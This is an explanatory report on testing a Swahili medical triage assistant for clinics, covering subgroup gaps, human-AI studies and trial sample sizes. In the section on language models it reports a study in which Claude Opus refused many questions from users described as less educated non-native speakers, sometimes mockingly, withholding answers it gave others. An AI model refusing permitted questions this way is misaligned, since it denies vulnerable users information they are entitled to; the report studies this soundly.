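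The researchers also compared ways of choosing a model when only local data are available. Choosing models whose internal features revealed the least about patients' age, sex or race led to smaller gaps elsewhere, on average, than choosing the model with the smallest local gap. A developer can use this rule, but a clinic usually can't inspect a model's internal features, so it should ask for each group's results at several sites, then test the leading candidates on its own patients. The evidence on race is more limited than the evidence on age and sex, because only one of the five outside datasets recorded race.

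A small gap between groups isn't enough to recommend a model. Yang and colleagues warn that forcing equal error rates can make results worse for every group. In some of their experiments, it also made the models' confidence less reliable for some groups than for others. A clinic should prefer a model that misses 10% of urgent cases in one group and 12% in another over one that misses 20% in both.

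The later paper *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* found that a newer kind of model, which learns from images and text together, missed disease more often in women, younger patients and Black patients across five public collections of chest X-rays. These gaps were larger than those of radiologists. This supports the finding that models perform unequally across groups, but it isn't a replication of the result about corrections failing at other hospitals.

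### Language models and the people who use them

A language model may do worse for some users because of how they write, or because it changes its answers based on who they appear to be. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) tested for the second problem by putting a short description of a user before each of 1,817 multiple-choice questions, without changing the questions. GPT-4, Claude Opus and Llama 3 8B were all less accurate on questions about common misconceptions when the description was of someone with little education or limited English. The differences were smaller on science questions, where GPT-4's drop for less educated users was not statistically significant.

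Claude Opus refused to answer almost 11% of questions from users described as less educated non-native speakers, compared with 3.6% when the user was not described. Poole-Dayan and colleagues read the refusals and found condescending or mocking language in 44% of Claude's responses to less educated users. The model had answered some of the same questions correctly for other users, so it was withholding information it could have given.

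The experiment shows that a description of the user alone can change a model's answer, but not how often this happens in ordinary use. No real users took part. Language models wrote most of the descriptions, and Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge that these may exaggerate stereotypes. Few people introduce themselves before asking a question, but some assistants now remember personal details from earlier conversations, and the triage assistant might see a patient's record. The three models tested date from 2024 or earlier.

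In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina and colleagues (2025) instead altered patients' messages by adding typing errors, extra spaces, uncertain phrasing or dramatic language, while keeping the medical facts the same. These changes made the four models they tested roughly 7 to 9% more likely to advise patients to manage their condition at home. This is closer to what the clinics need to know, although real patients may write differently from the researchers' altered messages.

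*Sense and Sensitivity* (2026), a later comparison of clinicians with five models, also altered cues to patients' gender. Average accuracy fell by 2.2 percentage points for a Llama model, 3.3 for Google's medical model MedGemma and 3.4 for GPT-4o. The paper's results on tone are harder to interpret, because the altered messages came from only some of the datasets used for the baseline. These models are much weaker than the best models of late 2026, so the percentages may not apply to a current assistant, but the clinics can repeat the method on their own.

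They should also check that the assistant distinguishes between patients at all. In *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025), models recommended further medical resources for nearly all messages in a collection about cancer. An assistant that flagged every message would miss no urgent cases in any group, so it would show no gap between groups, but it would be useless for triage.

Testing the assistant on real messages from older and younger patients shows how well it serves each group, but the groups may also differ in their illnesses. Changing only the stated age in each message shows whether age affects the assistant's responses, but misses differences in how older people write. The clinics therefore need both tests. Logs of real use cannot always replace them because they may not record the relevant traits. Seegmiller and Preum, for instance, grouped users by location and patterns of use, not by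 age or sex.

### Choosing groups and reporting their results

The clinics should start with patients for whom a missed message would do the most harm, and those for whom they have a specific reason to think the assistant might fail. Besides older patients, these could include pregnant women, parents writing about babies, and speakers of a regional variety of Swahili. If the assistant accepts dictation, the clinics should also include people with speech disorders. Mei, Choi and colleagues note in *Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies* that people with aphasia, a language disorder, rely on speech recognition more than most. Patients' work and medical history can also matter. *The Case for Local AI Development* argues that imported X-ray tools may fail for former miners in southern Africa who have tuberculosis and silicosis, a lung disease caused by dust.

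Testing combinations of traits can reveal problems that testing each trait separately would miss. In Koenecke and colleagues' study, the average word error rate was 17% for white women, 21% for white men, 30% for Black women and 41% for Black men. If the effects of race and sex had been additive, the rate for Black men would have been 34%.

For the triage assistant, the clinics could group results by both age and how patients send messages. The invented counts below match the opening example's figures of 90% overall, 92% for younger patients and 72% for older ones.

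| Patients | Urgent messages | Caught | Sensitivity | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 60, typed | 700 | 651 | 93% | ±2 points |
| Under 60, dictated | 200 | 177 | 89% | ±4 points |
| 60 or over, typed | 60 | 51 | 85% | ±9 points |
| 60 or over, dictated | 40 | 21 | 53% | ±15 points |

The gap between age groups is about 8 points for typed messages and 36 for dictated ones. Chance could explain the first gap but not the second, so the developer should start by examining speech recognition. If it transcribes older patients' speech accurately, the cause must be something else, perhaps how they describe symptoms aloud.

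These margins assume that each message is independent. If a few patients sent most of the dictated messages, the true margin is wider, because one person's accent or microphone affects all of that person's messages. The report should therefore give the number of patients and messages in each group. Random sampling also produces few messages from small groups, so the clinics may need to collect extra messages from those groups.

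Some traits are harder to test because clinics may not be allowed to record them, or patients may not want to disclose them. Clinics can recruit volunteers who agree to share the information only for the test. They can also change the trait in otherwise identical messages, which requires no information about real patients, or directly measure the suspected cause of errors, such as sound quality, spelling or features of a dialect.

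Guessing a person's group from a name or address is less reliable, and it usually makes a gap look smaller. Suppose the assistant catches 90% of urgent messages from one group and 70% from another of equal size. If the guesses are right 80% of the time, the measured rates will be 86% (0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 70%) and 74%, so a 20-point gap will look like 12 points. This assumes wrong guesses are unrelated to the assistant's mistakes. Guessing sensitive traits also raises privacy concerns.

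### Gaps that arise by chance

Critics of disaggregated evaluation object that anyone who divides the results in enough ways will find a group that did badly. They are right about the arithmetic. If 20 groups don't really differ, and each group's test is independent with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%.

*Measurement Under Selection* (Repantis, Gawde and Singh, 2026) proposes a procedure called JANUS to guard against this. Auditors list the properties to test before looking at the errors, then split the cases into two parts. In the first part, they compare the error rates of cases with and without each property, and shuffle the property labels to see how large a difference chance can produce. They then use the second part to recheck the properties whose differences stand out from the shuffled results. In one analysis of a test on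 long documents, 20 of 34 properties had differences of at least 10 percentage points in the first part. Only one stood out from the shuffled results, and its difference shrank from 36 points to 5 in the second part.

JANUS also misses real gaps when there are few cases. In simulations with 115 to 160 cases, it confirmed a true 15-point difference less than 10% of the time, so a group that does not pass such a filter may still be getting worse results. In the researchers' controlled test, JANUS was no better at finding real patterns than the established Benjamini–Hochberg correction, and it produced more false alarms in simulations with no real patterns.

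Benjamini–Hochberg starts from each group's p-value, which is the chance of seeing a gap at least that large if there were no real difference. Suppose five groups have p-values of 0.004, 0.03, 0.04, 0.20 and 0.60, and the clinics will accept 10% of reported gaps being false on average. They compare the smallest p-value with 0.10 × 1/5 = 0.02, the next with 0.04, then 0.06, 0.08 and 0.10. The third is the last to fall below its limit, so they report the first three gaps. The 10% average holds only under certain conditions on how the tests are related.

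It also helps to check whether a difference between groups has a plausible cause. *Responsible Benchmarking of Fairness for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2026) found that speakers aged 31 to 45 had higher error rates than both younger and older speakers in the collection that Ginjala and colleagues used. Nothing about middle age should make speech harder to recognise, so the paper attributes the result to age groups that were poorly balanced on other traits.

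The clinics can separate groups they chose in advance from those they found by searching the results. If they find a bad result by searching, they should check it on new messages before acting on it. They chose older patients in advance because a missed message could be fatal, so they shouldn't dismiss a bad result for this group just because it isn't statistically significant. If the assistant catches 75% of older patients' urgent messages and the margin of error is 15 points, the clinics need more messages from this group before they can decide.

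## Trying the system with the people who will use it

All these tests give the assistant a message and score its output. At the clinics, a patient first decides which symptoms to mention, and a nurse then decides whether to act on a flag. Suppose the assistant catches 90% of urgent messages that mention the key symptom and 40% of those that leave it out (invented figures). If 80% of urgent patients mention it, the assistant catches 80% of urgent messages (0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 40%). If nurses act promptly on 85% of those flags, only 68% of urgent patients get prompt care because of a flag. Nurses who read every message without the assistant might do better.

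### People using chatbots for medical decisions

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised study at the University of Oxford that tested whether language models help people decide what to do about a medical problem. The researchers gave 1,298 adults in the UK written scenarios describing a patient's symptoms, daily life and medical history. Participants chose one of five courses of action, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they had considered. Three doctors had agreed on the right action for each of the ten scenarios, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

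The researchers randomly assigned each participant to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that could use whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a trusted website, such as the National Health Service's. Each group gave 600 answers. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models, and checked how often the models mentioned a relevant condition in their conversations with participants.

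| Model | Right action, model alone | Relevant condition, model alone | Relevant condition mentioned to participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 64.7% | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 48.8% | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 55.5% | 90.8% | 73.2% |

Participants using the models chose the right action less than 44.2% of the time and named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time. The control group did about as well at choosing an action and had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition. If participants using the models named one in a third of their answers, the control group would have named one in about 47%.

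Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found that in 16 of them the participant's first message left out necessary details. Only seven of those 16 participants mentioned further symptoms later. The models also gave inconsistent advice. Two people described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, but a model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

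Even when a model made a correct suggestion, participants often didn't use it. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34% of these were relevant. Of the conditions participants put in their final answers, 39% were relevant, so participants did little better than if they had picked at random from the models' suggestions.

The scoring may exaggerate the gap between the models alone and the people using them. An answer counted as correct if it included at least one relevant condition, so a model that listed many conditions had more chances to be right than a participant, who named 1.33 on average. This doesn't affect the results for the course of action, where participants had to pick a single option.

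Bean and colleagues then checked whether cheaper tests could have predicted these results. They gave the models 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a test based on medical licensing exams. The models' scores were largely uncorrelated with how well people did when using the models. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the exam questions about a condition while fewer than 20% of its users gave the right answer.

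They also replaced the participants with simulated patients, using GPT-4o to read the scenario and talk to the model being tested. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 61% of the time, far more often than people did. Their results also varied less. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, they chose the right action either every time or never. How well they did on a scenario was only weakly related to how well people did at choosing an action, and was unrelated to how well people did at naming conditions. The clinics can use simulated patients to find obvious faults cheaply, but these results give them no reason to trust the scores.

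The study ran from August to October 2024, and its models are far behind those of late 2026. A current model that asks about missing symptoms might recover much of the information that participants left out. It could also make fewer and clearer suggestions, though a higher exam score alone wouldn't show that. The participants were also only imagining an illness. A real patient can report symptoms that no scenario lists, but may be frightened or in pain. The study's percentages therefore shouldn't be applied to a new triage assistant, but a developer can repeat the method for the cost of recruiting participants.

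Models working alone now achieve much stronger results. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 2026) describes a study, published that month in *Science*, in which the company's MAI-DxO system and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%. This test is more demanding than an exam because the system has to gather the information it needs. But the study does not measure how well patients or physicians would do with the system's help. In the Oxford study, GPT-4o alone also outperformed the participants, yet the people who used it did no better than the control group.

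### Eye screening in Thailand

The workplace can also change the inputs a model receives. Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina that can cause blindness if nobody catches it early. Thailand had about 4.5 million people with diabetes and only 200 retinal specialists. Nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the photos away, and results could take ten weeks. Google had developed a system that identified the disease with more than 90% accuracy and could return a result within ten minutes.

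Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, observed and interviewed nurses at 11 Thai clinics that used the system. They found that the image quality it required conflicted with conditions in the clinics. MIT Technology Review's *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020) reports that developers had trained the system on high-quality images and set it to reject poor ones. Nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and the system rejected more than a fifth of the images. Patients whose images were rejected had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, even when the nurse saw no sign of disease. The system also had to upload each image, and at one clinic with a slow connection, staff screened only ten patients in the first two hours.

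Rejecting poor images protects a system's accuracy on the rest, so an accuracy figure can hide how many patients got no result. Suppose a system rejects the images of 21% of patients and catches 91% of disease in the others. If the disease is equally common in both groups, only 72% of patients with the disease get the right answer that day (0.79 × 91%). Some of the rest will be diagnosed only if they attend a second appointment. A test report should therefore give the share of patients who got a usable result as well as the accuracy of those results. One average may not be enough, because rejection rates can vary widely. *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy*, in the trade magazine Retinal Physician, gives a range of 8% to 39% for images rejected in Thailand.

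The system did well when researchers measured its accuracy in routine screening. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) analysed results for 7,651 patients at nine primary care sites in Thailand's national programme. Specialists reread every image as a safety check, and a separate panel of retina specialists provided the reference diagnosis.

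| For disease that threatens sight | System | Specialists who reread the images |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 91.4% | 84.8% |
| Specificity | 95.4% | 95.5% |
| Positive predictive value | 79.2% | 75.6% |

The system caught more disease than the specialists with about the same specificity, so its accuracy had carried over to Thai clinics. These results came out two years after Beede and colleagues' paper, but the screening ran from December 2018 to March 2020, before that paper was published. They therefore don't show that the clinics had fixed the problems it described. The two studies also measured different things, and a system can match specialists on accuracy while sending many patients on unnecessary journeys. Raumviboonsuk and colleagues excluded people when staff could not photograph their eyes. They referred 31.5% of patients to a specialist, including those with ungradable images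 or poor eyesight as well as those with signs of disease.

### AI Consult in Nairobi

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a year's internship. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025), by researchers from Penda and OpenAI, describes AI Consult, a tool that uses GPT-4o to check the officers' notes during a visit but leaves every decision to them. It shows a green mark if it finds no problem, a yellow one for moderate concerns, and a red pop-up for serious ones, which the officer must acknowledge.

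Penda randomly gave the tool to half the officers in each of 15 clinics, and the study covered 39,849 visits between January and April 2025. A panel of 108 physicians rated a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which officers had the tool. The table shows how much less often officers with the tool made each type of error.

| Type of error | First month | Main period (March and April) |
|---|---|---|
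| Taking the patient's history | 17% | 32% |
| Ordering tests | 14% | 10% |
| Diagnosis | 6% | 16% |
| Treatment | 4% | 13% |

In the main period, officers avoided one treatment error for every 14 visits with the tool. That implies that about 57% of visits without the tool had treatment errors, compared with 49% of visits with it, so the tool helped, but most errors remained. In the first month, chance could explain the differences in diagnosis and treatment.

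Korom and colleagues attribute much of the later improvement to the way Penda introduced the tool. At first, officers with the tool left red warnings unresolved in 35% to 40% of visits, almost as often as officers who never saw the warnings. Penda appointed an experienced user at each clinic to help colleagues, coached officers individually, and told each one how they compared with others. The rate fell to 20% among officers with the tool and stayed at about 40% among the rest. But during the first month Penda also stopped the tool from requesting tests the clinics couldn't do, and cut its average response time to under three seconds after finding that slow responses often came too late to be useful. The study can't separate the effect of the coaching from the effect of these changes.

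Some of the improvement in the ratings could be in the notes rather than the care, because physicians judged the written record and officers with the tool wrote longer notes. When two physicians rated the same visit, they agreed only modestly on whether it contained an error (kappa between 0.22 and 0.29). OpenAI paid for the study and took part in the analysis. Patients reported no clear benefit. After eight days, 3.8% of those who saw officers with the tool said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that chance could explain.

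A later trial at Penda, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), measured patients' outcomes more carefully. It randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics to work with or without the tool and enrolled 9,691 patients. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included unresolved symptoms that brought the patient back, an unplanned move to emergency care, and harm such as a missed diagnosis. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the group with the tool and 2.0% in the control group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The trial therefore doesn't show a benefit, and it makes a large one unlikely.

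The tool did improve the officers' written work again. Expert reviewers of 2,000 visits were more likely to find the diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate when the officer had the tool. They also examined 1,000 red warnings and rated 92% mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Officers followed only 20% of these warnings fully and 57% partly, and the reviewers considered the officers' response unjustified in 72% of cases. Penda offered no extra incentives to use the tool in this trial. The effect might have been larger if officers had followed more of the warnings, but the trial can't confirm that.

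The control group may also have learned from the tool. The trial began four days after the earlier study ended, in the same clinics and with a new random assignment, so some control officers had probably used the tool that spring. In the earlier study, officers learned to avoid mistakes before any warning appeared, and the share of their visits that triggered an initial red warning fell from 45% to 35%. Habits like these would make the two groups more alike.

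The Penda studies are good evidence that a general model can be useful far from where its developer tested it. Penda gave GPT-4o local treatment guidelines, information about local diseases and examples of each warning level, but didn't train it further. Members of the public got no benefit from GPT-4o in the Oxford study, while Penda's officers made fewer errors with it. One likely reason is that the tool read the notes the officers were already writing, so they didn't have to decide what to ask. The studies don't test a model that reads patients' own messages, in Swahili or any other language, so the triage clinics still have to test that themselves.

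### How often do good benchmark scores fail to help people?

A few case studies can't show how often systems that score well on benchmarks fail the people who use them, and neither can a larger collection if the cases were chosen for their outcome. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (Mondal and Bhardwaj, 2026) describes 28 cases from education, software, health care and law. It argues that in these cases systems scored well on a benchmark but did not deliver what people needed, and concludes that the problem is systematic rather than anecdotal.

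The collection doesn't support that conclusion. Mondal and Bhardwaj do not say how they searched for cases or which ones they left out, and their table presents every case as an example of the problem. A list of 28 failures would look the same whether such systems fail 5% of the time or 95%. Some entries aren't AI deployments. For one, Mondal and Bhardwaj infer that AI summaries could harm learning from psychology experiments, published in 2006 and 2011, on how students remember what they study. The count of cases also varies within the paper between 24, 25 and 28. To estimate how often systems fail, researchers would have to list deployments before knowing their results and then follow all of them, including successes such as the Thai system's accuracy.

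The paper's recommendations are more useful than its count. Mondal and Bhardwaj define a system's utility as the change in what a person can do because of it:

utility = capability after using the system − capability before, or without it.

Mondal and Bhardwaj recommend comparing people alone, the system alone, and people with the system, and reporting results separately for each group of users. They also recommend checking later whether people have lost skills they need when the system is unavailable. The Oxford study made the three-way comparison, and without it the models' 95% score on naming conditions would have looked like a success. Mondal and Bhardwaj also propose using simulated users to save time, but accept that researchers must first check these against real users.

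### Silent running, supervised pilot and controlled trial

The triage clinics can test the assistant in three stages. Each stage exposes patients to more risk than the last and provides evidence that the earlier stages can't.

In silent running, the assistant processes real messages as they arrive, but nurses and patients don't see its output. Mass General Brigham tested its sepsis model this way. Silent running shows how accurate the assistant is on the clinics' own messages, how many flags nurses would receive each day, how many messages it can't process, and whether it is fast enough at busy times. In Thailand, a silent run could have revealed the rejected photographs before anyone had to travel to a second appointment. At Penda, one with every clinic connected might have revealed the slow responses.

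It can't show whether nurses would act on the flags. It also can't fully test an assistant that asks patients questions, because the patients never see them. To test that, the developer needs volunteers to use the assistant with invented symptoms, as in the Oxford study. The volunteers should include older people and others for whom the assistant may work less well.

The clinics also need to decide in advance what to do if the silent assistant flags an emergency. During Penda's first study, the tool ran silently for officers in the control group. It produced several red warnings, which the officer couldn't see, about a young adult with chest pain who later died. A clinician who isn't otherwise involved in the test could promptly check the most serious silent warnings. This could save a life, though it would make the comparison with ordinary care less exact.

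In a supervised pilot, nurses at one or two clinics see the flags, while a clinician also reads every message and can correct mistakes before they reach a patient. Observers watch how nurses work and ask why they ignored particular flags. The clinics can record the share of correct flags that nurses acted on, the share of wrong flags they followed, and how long each message takes. Penda's staff found some of the tool's faults only by watching officers use it with patients. In an earlier version, officers had to click a button to get advice and did so in only about 60% of visits, so Penda made the next version run automatically.

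A pilot can reveal common dangers and show that the assistant is usable, but it can't show that the assistant makes patients better off. There is no comparison group, the extra clinician catches errors that would otherwise cause harm, and the first clinics to volunteer are often the most enthusiastic. A pilot is also too small to rule out rare harms. If 300 patients take part and none is seriously injured, the true rate of serious injury could still be as high as about 1 in 100.

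A controlled trial compares care with and without the assistant. The clinics could randomly assign individual nurses to use it, as Penda did, or assign whole clinics. Nurses with the assistant may pass on what they learn from it to colleagues without it, which makes the two groups more alike. Assigning whole clinics reduces this problem but requires more patients, because patients at the same clinic tend to have similar results.

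The choice of outcome largely determines the size of the trial. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference d between two rates that average p, each group needs roughly

n = 16 × p × (1 − p) / d²

patients. Suppose the clinics want to detect a rise from 70% to 80% in the share of urgent patients who get prompt care. They need 16 × 0.75 × 0.25 / 0.1² = 300 urgent patients in each group. Agweyu and colleagues multiplied their number by 1.5 because patients of the same officer tend to have similar results, which here would give 450. With 5% of messages urgent, that means about 9,000 messages per group.

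Trials of rarer outcomes need far more patients. Agweyu and colleagues planned their trial to detect a fall in treatment failure from 2% to 1%. By the same formula, detecting a fall from 2% to 1.5% would take about 16,500 patients per group, more than three times as many as they had. For the triage clinics, prompt care for urgent patients is a reasonable main outcome. It is common enough to measure and, unlike the accuracy of the flags, it depends on what patients write and what nurses do. The clinics should also count serious harm, even though the trial will be too small to detect a modest difference.

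A trial tests the assistant together with its alert settings, the clinics' staffing and the nurses' training. If the clinics coach nurses every week during the trial and then stop, the benefit may not last.

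## Designing the qualification test

After silent running, the clinics have thousands of real messages and a record of what the assistant did with each one. The qualification test uses these messages to determine whether nurses may begin to rely on the assistant's flags, at first in a supervised pilot. The order of the steps matters because anyone who sets the pass mark or drops awkward cases after seeing the results can make almost any system pass.

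The trial of IDx-DR, an AI system that detects diabetic eye disease, is a good model for a qualification test. As reported in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (2018), Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten US primary care practices, whose own staff took the photographs after four hours of training. The system caught 87% of disease in the trial, whereas a nearly identical version had caught 97% on a laboratory dataset. Abràmoff and colleagues think the sensitivity fell partly because the trial's patients were less selected, and partly because experts judged their eyes from wider, stereoscopic photographs that could reveal disease the system's own images didn't show.

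### The intended use and the errors that matter

The clinics begin by writing down what the assistant will do, for whom and within what limits. It flags urgent messages that adults type or dictate in Swahili, and a nurse reads every unflagged message by the end of the next day. It does not handle messages about children or reply to patients. Any use outside this description needs its own test. The IDx-DR trial left out people with blurred vision or other lasting symptoms, so it is a poor guide to how well the system would work for them.

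Next, the clinics list the possible errors and their consequences. If the model doesn't flag an urgent message, the message could wait a day, and a false flag takes up a nurse's time. Failing to flag an obvious emergency, such as heavy bleeding in pregnancy, is serious enough to need its own limit.

The clinics also decide how to count messages that the assistant can't process. In the IDx-DR trial, 33 people got no result because their photographs were too poor to analyze, and ten of them had the disease. Abràmoff and colleagues reported these people separately. Counting the ten as missed would lower sensitivity from 87% to 83% (173 of 208), which would be fair unless staff sent everyone without a result to a specialist, in which case it would be too harsh.

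### The pass mark and the comparison

Mukundan and colleagues argue that no single accuracy threshold suits every use. They advise setting the standard before testing where feasible, and justifying it by how serious and reversible the errors are and what the alternatives are. The obvious alternative is current practice. Abràmoff and colleagues cite earlier studies in which eye doctors examining patients directly caught 33%, 34% and 73% of cases. A system that catches 85% still misses about one case in seven, but it could be a large improvement on those rates.

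The right balance between missed cases and false alarms depends on the use. For a test used to decide who needs a laboratory test for tuberculosis, the World Health Organization (WHO) aims for 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity, according to *Computer-aided detection of tuberculosis from chest radiographs in a tuberculosis prevalence survey*. This target allows many unnecessary laboratory tests so that few patients are missed.

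Capacity for follow-up testing limits how many false alarms a programme can accept. *Computer-aided detection pragmatic threshold calibration in TB active case finding* (Carnimeo, Phillips and colleagues, 2026) describes a project in Manila that used AI to read chest X-rays. The project screened up to 87 people a day, but the laboratory could test only 30 of them, or about 35%. In the first two weeks the software referred 37.5% of the people screened, so the team raised the score needed for a referral.

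Suppose nurses at the triage clinics can promptly handle 190 flags per 1,000 messages. If 5% of messages are urgent, an assistant with 90% sensitivity and 85% specificity would produce 188 flags, so the clinics require specificity above 85%. They also require sensitivity above 85%. *A Seamless Design for the Combination of a Case–Control and a Cohort* recommends testing each measure against its own minimum and passing a system only if it meets both, which rules out an assistant that flags every message.

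The clinics could also compare the assistant with nurses reading the same messages. Suppose that of 283 urgent messages, the assistant and the nurses both catch 230, only the assistant catches 25, only the nurses catch 16, and both miss 12. The assistant is ahead by 9 messages, or 3.2 percentage points. The 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(25 + 16 − 9²/283) / 283 = 4.4 points.

The assistant could therefore plausibly be anywhere from 1.2 points worse than the nurses to 7.6 points better. This doesn't show that the assistant is better, but it would meet a rule, fixed in advance, that the assistant must be no more than 5 points worse. The same calculation can be used to compare the assistant with another model.

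The protocol must also state whether the measured result must only reach the pass mark or must also rule out a true value below it. Abràmoff and colleagues report that IDx-DR's sensitivity of 87.2% exceeded their goal of 85%. But their statistical test compared it with 75%, and the 95% interval ran from 81.8% to 91.2%. The trial is good evidence that sensitivity is above 75%, but doesn't establish that it is above 85%. If the true value is 87.2%, a trial would need more than 2,000 patients with the disease to show that sensitivity is above 85%.

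Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues (2026), *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy*, reports a newer trial with a clearer rule. The goals for a rival system, AEYE-DS, were 82% sensitivity and 87% specificity. In the main study, sensitivity was 93% (interval 83% to 97%) and specificity was 91% (88% to 94%), so both intervals were entirely above the goals. The paper, several of whose authors work for the system's maker, criticises earlier products for falling below 90%. However, its own sensitivity figure comes from only about 57 patients with the disease, and the interval also includes values below 90%.

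### How many messages the test needs

Write p₀ for the minimum sensitivity and p₁ for the sensitivity that the clinics expect. The number of urgent messages they need is

n = [z₁√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + z₂√(p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₁ − p₀)².

The value of z₁ sets the risk of passing an assistant whose true sensitivity is only p₀. For a one-sided risk of 5%, it is 1.645. The value of z₂ sets the power, which is the chance of passing an assistant whose true sensitivity is p₁. For 80% power, it is 0.842. With a minimum of 85% and an expected sensitivity of 90%,

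n = (1.645 × 0.357 + 0.842 × 0.300)² / 0.05² = 282.2,

which rounds up to 283 urgent messages. At 5% prevalence, the clinics would have to label about 5,660 randomly drawn messages to find them (283/0.05). The same formula reproduces the 149 patients with disease that Abràmoff and colleagues planned for, using their minimum of 75%, expected sensitivity of 85%, one-sided risk of 2.5% and power of 85%.

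With 283 urgent messages, the assistant passes if it catches at least 251, or 88.7%. The pass mark is well above the 85% minimum so that an assistant with a true sensitivity of 85% or less is unlikely to pass. An assistant with a true sensitivity of 87% meets the standard but has less than a one-in-four chance of passing. The clinics must decide whether to accept that risk, because the number of messages needed to reduce it rises steeply as the expected sensitivity gets closer to the minimum.

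| Aim | Urgent messages | Random messages at 5% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| Show that sensitivity exceeds 85% if it is truly 95% | 60 | 1,200 |
| Show that it exceeds 85% if it is truly 90% | 283 | 5,660 |
| Show that it exceeds 85% if it is truly 88% | 824 | 16,480 |
| Estimate a sensitivity of 90% to within 5 points | 138 | 2,766 |

The last row answers a different question. *A simple nomogram for sample size for estimating sensitivity and specificity* gives the formula, due to Buderer, for estimating a sensitivity s to within a margin L at prevalence π:

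total cases = 1.96² × s × (1 − s) / (L² × π).

The tuberculosis survey in South Africa also set its minimum number of confirmed cases at 138. That is enough to estimate sensitivity, but if an assistant's true sensitivity is 90%, the test has only about an even chance of showing that it exceeds 85%. The test needs no extra messages to measure specificity to within one percentage point, because a random sample of 5,660 includes about 5,377 that aren't urgent.

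A much smaller test leaves wide uncertainty. If the assistant catches 45 of 50 urgent messages, the usual formula for a margin of error gives 90% ± 8 points, but that formula is unreliable for small samples and high percentages. Wilson's interval is better. For a measured share p and z = 1.96, it is

[p + z²/(2n) ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n),

which runs from about 79% to 96%. These 50 messages don't show whether the assistant meets the 85% standard.

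For obvious emergencies, the clinics may want to see no misses at all. If the true miss rate is r, the chance of no misses in n independent trials is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence:

r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n.

With 300 trials and no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 1%, as already mentioned for a pilot. To lower the limit to 0.1%, the clinics would need about 3,000 trials without a failure. Real messages about obvious emergencies are rare, so the clinics might have to write most of these test cases themselves. The limit would then apply only to emergencies like the ones they wrote.

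### When every group must pass

Suppose the clinics divide their patients into five groups, each with its own 283 urgent messages, and require the assistant to pass in every group. If its true sensitivity is 90% in each group, it has an 80% chance of passing each one. If the results are independent, its chance of passing all five is 0.8⁵, or 33%, so a good assistant would fail about two times out of three.

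Because an assistant must pass in every group, one whose sensitivity is 85% or less in even one group has at most a 5% chance of passing overall. The clinics therefore don't need to correct for multiple comparisons, as they would when searching for gaps. They do need more power in each group. To give a good assistant an 80% chance of passing in all five groups, each group needs 95.6% power (0.8^(1/5)), which takes 485 urgent messages per group, or 2,425 in all.

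The clinics could test fewer messages by requiring a sensitivity above 85% overall and above 75% in each group. With the same true sensitivity of 90%, they would need about 70 urgent messages per group. This rule would catch a severe failure, such as the 53% sensitivity for older patients' dictated messages in the earlier example, but an assistant with 80% sensitivity in one group could still pass. The clinics should choose the lower limit based on the level of care they would accept for the patients concerned, and only then work out how much testing it requires.

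### Drawing and labelling the messages

The sample should cover every clinic and every day of the week over a stated period, with the messages exactly as patients sent them. The formulas assume independent cases, so the clinics take only one message per patient. They exclude any message the developer has used for training or tuning. If malaria is seasonal, a sample from the dry season can't show how well the assistant would do in the rainy season.

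Local clinicians who speak Swahili then label the messages without seeing the assistant's flags. Even a small error rate in these labels can distort the result, because urgent messages are rare. Suppose 50 of 1,000 messages are urgent and the assistant flags 45 of them, a sensitivity of 90%. One clinician labels all 50 correctly but also mislabels 2% of the other 950, or 19 messages, as urgent. If the assistant flags about two of those 19, its measured sensitivity drops to 47 of 69, or 68%, and a good assistant fails the test.

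If three clinicians each made such mistakes independently and the majority decided, the measured sensitivity would be about 88%. Both eye-disease trials used three readers and a majority vote, and the readers did not know the system's result. In practice, clinicians often hesitate over the same ambiguous messages, so their mistakes are not fully independent. It helps to write clear rules for what counts as urgent and to check what happened to the patient afterwards.

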